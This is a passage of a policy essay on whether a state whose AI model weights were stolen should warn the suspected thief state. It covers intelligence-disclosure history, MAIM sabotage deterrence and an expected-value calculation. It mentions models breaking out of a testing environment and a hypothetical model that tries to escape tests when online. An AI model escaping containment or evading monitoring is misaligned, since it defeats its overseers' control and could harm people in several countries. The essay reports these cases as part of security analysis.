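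In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The United States released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about it. According to Green and Long, the ability to intercept these communications was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change in their procedures. Green and Long contrast this with CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme, described in East German intelligence sources, for interfering with Soviet military command. Washington did not reveal it to the Soviets because it offered a potentially large advantage in war and they could probably have fixed the weaknesses it used.

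Whether it is better to tell a rival or stay silent can change over time. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) examines how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines. As Long explained in International Security's podcast *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), Washington guarded this ability closely in the 1960s because it gave unique warning of Soviet plans for war. After an American spy ring betrayed it, the Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the ability, and this time they talked about it in Congress. They thought the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines and hoped to persuade Moscow that it could not compete.

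By these tests, A's intercept is more like CANOPY WING, and A's ability to spot a large computing centre from outside is more like the submarine tracking of the 1980s.

Long also argued that revealing a secret capability in a crisis usually achieves little unless the government can make its gains last. The opponent may back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. To make its gains last, A would have to recover every copy of the stolen model, and it could never be sure that it had. A would probably gain more by revealing a secret capability in calmer times, to show potential thieves in general that it can trace stolen models.

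Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can show what it can do while hiding the technical details. For example, A could tell B exactly how large the copied file was. This would prove that A knew about the theft, but B could not easily tell whether the number came from a log, an informant or an intercept.

### Who else should hear about it?

This section has mostly considered what B would learn. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, are more concerned with other states, and argue that exposing a violation can weaken the rule as well as strengthen it. States that learn how common violations are may stop worrying about their own reputations, and a state that feels threatened by a violation may break the rule too, in self-defence. People usually assume that exposure strengthens the rule, because the violator may face punishment and everyone else can see that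 somebody is checking.

One formal model has a state that enforces a rule, a violator and a third state that might follow the violator's example. The enforcer should hide the violation only if publicity wouldn't make the violator stop and would probably lead the third state to break the rule too. Otherwise, it should publicise the violation. A test of the model used declassified documents on American decisions about other countries' secret nuclear weapons programmes. The United States concealed what it knew when its officials thought that a programme was irreversible and that other countries would follow. The documents are good evidence of why officials kept quiet, but they can't show that more countries would have built weapons if officials had spoken out.

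The case for concealment seems to apply fairly well to stolen AI models. B is unlikely to give up a valuable model because of bad publicity, and a neighbour that learns B has it may want to steal one too. States also have no settled rule against such thefts, and Carnegie and Carson suggest that rules may be most fragile when they are new. But they also find that concealment can damage confidence in a rule, because states start to suspect that others are secretly breaking it.

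Secrecy between rivals can also make a crisis easier to control. The article cites Carson's earlier finding that states sometimes collude to hide provocative wartime events. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American leaders knew but said nothing in public, partly to avoid pressure to widen the war. If A keeps its complaint private, B can stop what it is doing or compensate A without publicly backing down, and A's leaders face less pressure to retaliate. This is a reason to avoid publicity, but it doesn't count against telling B. A private message would even assure B that A wants to keep the matter quiet.

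### Why warn a state that is keeping the model?

A may want to warn B that the stolen model might be unsafe to run, even if B is guilty and will never give it back. The laboratory knows how the model behaved in tests and has built monitoring around it, while B may have only the weights. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI itself was testing them. An agency in a hurry to use a stolen model might be less careful than OpenAI, and a model that escaped from it could do damage in both countries.

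A's precautions could also alarm B. After the theft, A might disconnect government networks, change passwords at power companies and put its military hackers on alert. B's armed forces could think A was preparing to attack, especially if they didn't know that another agency in B had stolen a model. A could reduce this risk by telling B that it was taking defensive measures in response to a security breach. The thieves would probably guess which breach A meant, but B's generals would have a peaceful explanation for A's actions.

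The main objection is that safety advice helps the thief. If A explains how to control the model, B gets a better model, and other states learn that if they steal a model, the victim may help them use it. This is a strong argument against giving B the laboratory's monitoring tools, or methods that make the model obey instructions more reliably. It is a much weaker argument against describing a danger. If A told B that the model tries to escape from tests when it has internet access, and B believed it, B would probably keep the model offline, which would also make it less useful for attacking A's hospitals.

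B might not believe the warning, because any victim would want the thief to think the stolen model is dangerous. A could describe a test for B to run, although this might also teach B how to make the model attack on purpose. The laboratory could instead publish the danger as ordinary safety research, without mentioning the theft. B would then learn about the danger without learning that A had noticed the theft. Publication would be too slow if A had reason to think B was about to connect the model to the internet.

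A should generally be willing to warn B about a danger that could spread beyond B's own computers, but withhold information that would mainly make the model more useful. The two will sometimes overlap, since a model that stays inside its test environment is also more useful.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to stop any state from racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). States would threaten to sabotage a rival's project if it became too dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible actions, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supplies. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the threat is supposed to make countries,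 specifically the United States and China, hold back dangerous AI development.

If B used a stolen model as a shortcut to superintelligence, MAIM would give A a reason to threaten B's data centres. The threat would do little to recover the model, since B could keep copies elsewhere. To deter B, A would have to say what it objected to and how B could avoid an attack. A could not do this by silently disrupting B's computers, because B might not realise that A was responsible. When the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians at first suspected faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people, as Baliga and colleagues recount.

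MAIM could also make governments less willing to report real accidents. If B's most advanced model malfunctioned, B would have to consider whether A had sabotaged it. If B then notified A, it might be telling a saboteur how well the attack had worked. B would be in the same position as A after the theft.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's work for the threat to succeed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows for. A warning would then be awkward, because A could not prove that it was watching B's project without giving B some idea of what to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* agrees that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, but argues that states could increase both. If they increased visibility through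 agreed inspections, A could cite an inspector's findings in a warning without revealing its secret sources.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Questioning B before acting would then be much more important, since A might otherwise bomb B because of planted evidence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford is also sceptical of the proposal, which he describes as drawing on nuclear deterrence. The comparison is weakest on attribution, because a government can usually tell where a missile came from.

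Commentators also disagree about whether such a threat is defensive. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The AI Frontiers article replies that the coercion lies in seeking total dominance through superintelligence, and that a rival's threat to stop it is closer to self-defence. B is unlikely to be persuaded. If A has threatened B's data centres, B may read even a polite notice about a stolen model as preparation for an attack.

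### A calculation for the invented case

To compare the benefits with the harm, suppose A's officials score each outcome in points, with silence at zero. The scores are only illustrative.

| Message | Gain if B is guilty | Cost if B is guilty | Gain if B is innocent | Cost if B is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed warning | 20 | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Vaguer warning | 15 | 15 | 60 | 5 |

A guilty B might steal less in future or run the model more carefully, but it would also hide the copy and look for A's sources. An innocent B might find the copy, with a small risk that somebody in its police would alert the thieves. If p is the probability that B's government is guilty, the detailed warning is worth

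p × (20 − 35) + (1 − p) × (60 − 5) = 55 − 70p.

The detailed warning is better than silence as long as p, A's level of suspicion that B is responsible, is below 55/70, or 78.6 per cent. At 77 per cent, it is worth about 1 point. If B then refuses to help and A's suspicion rises to 83 per cent, a second, equally revealing message would lose about 3 points. The vaguer warning is worth 55 × (1 − p), which is about 13 points at 77 per cent and 9 points at 83 per cent, so A should choose the vaguer warning both times.

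At 77 per cent suspicion, a small change in the scores reverses the answer on the detailed warning. If that warning lost 40 points when B was guilty, A should send it only below about 73 per cent. The advantage of the vaguer warning is much less sensitive to the scores. The table's scores treat it as equally helpful to an innocent B, which is generous because police can do more with server addresses. If it gained only 40 points when B was innocent, it would still be worth about 8 points at 77 per cent, and the detailed warning would be better only below about 57 per cent.

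The calculation leaves out leaks. Suppose any private message has a one in five chance of reaching the press, and A would lose 10 points from a leak because it would make B's leaders defensive. This lowers the expected value of each warning by 2 points, enough to turn the detailed one into a small loss at 77 per cent.

It also leaves out A's allies. One may have supplied the intercept and would share the loss if B cut off the source. Others may be the next victims and would want A to warn them, whatever A tells B.

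The calculation also leaves out later thefts. B and other states will learn from how A handles this one, so a warning that has only a slight net benefit today could be worth sending if it makes the next warning more credible. But sending it could be a mistake if A isn't prepared to act after the next theft.

### Choosing between silence, warning and accusation

A has more choices than the two warnings in the calculation. It can say nothing, ask for help, or accuse B privately or publicly.

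| Choice | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A keeps its sources and may be able to watch the copy | B may think nobody noticed and steal again |
| General warning | An innocent B can start looking, and a guilty one learns little | B may have too little detail to find the copy |
| Request for help | An innocent B has something definite to do | A guilty B can pretend to help while it hides the copy |
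| Private accusation | B's leaders know what A wants and can still stop quietly | A looks weak if nothing follows |
| Public accusation | Other possible victims can protect themselves and support sanctions | B's leaders find it harder to back down |

On 20 March, when A has only the server match, it would do best to combine the general warning with a request that B can easily grant, such as the 30-day order to preserve records. If B is innocent, staying silent would lose A the chance of B's help, and accusing B would make that help less likely.

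If B refuses, A shouldn't repeat the request with more evidence to try to persuade B. Another general message may still be worthwhile, especially to a different part of B's government. The police may have refused because another agency told them to, or because they didn't understand the request.

Once the intercept has made A about 99 per cent sure, even the vaguer warning is worth only about half a point. A slight risk of a leak would cancel that, so silence is better if A would write only in the hope of recovering the copy. A may still need to tell B about a dangerous fault in the model or explain its own defensive measures, but it can do so without saying who it thinks stole the weights.

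A private accusation makes sense at this stage if A has sanctions ready and B can avoid them by stopping. Before writing to B, A should make sure its own government will carry out the sanctions. The message should tell B what would count as stopping and when the sanctions would begin. It can state A's conclusion and leave out the intercept.

A public accusation is harder to justify while B's leaders might still respond in private. It becomes more attractive if they have refused and A can convince its allies without exposing the intercept. It may also be necessary if the same intruders are attacking other laboratories, but A should give those laboratories the technical details before it accuses B publicly.
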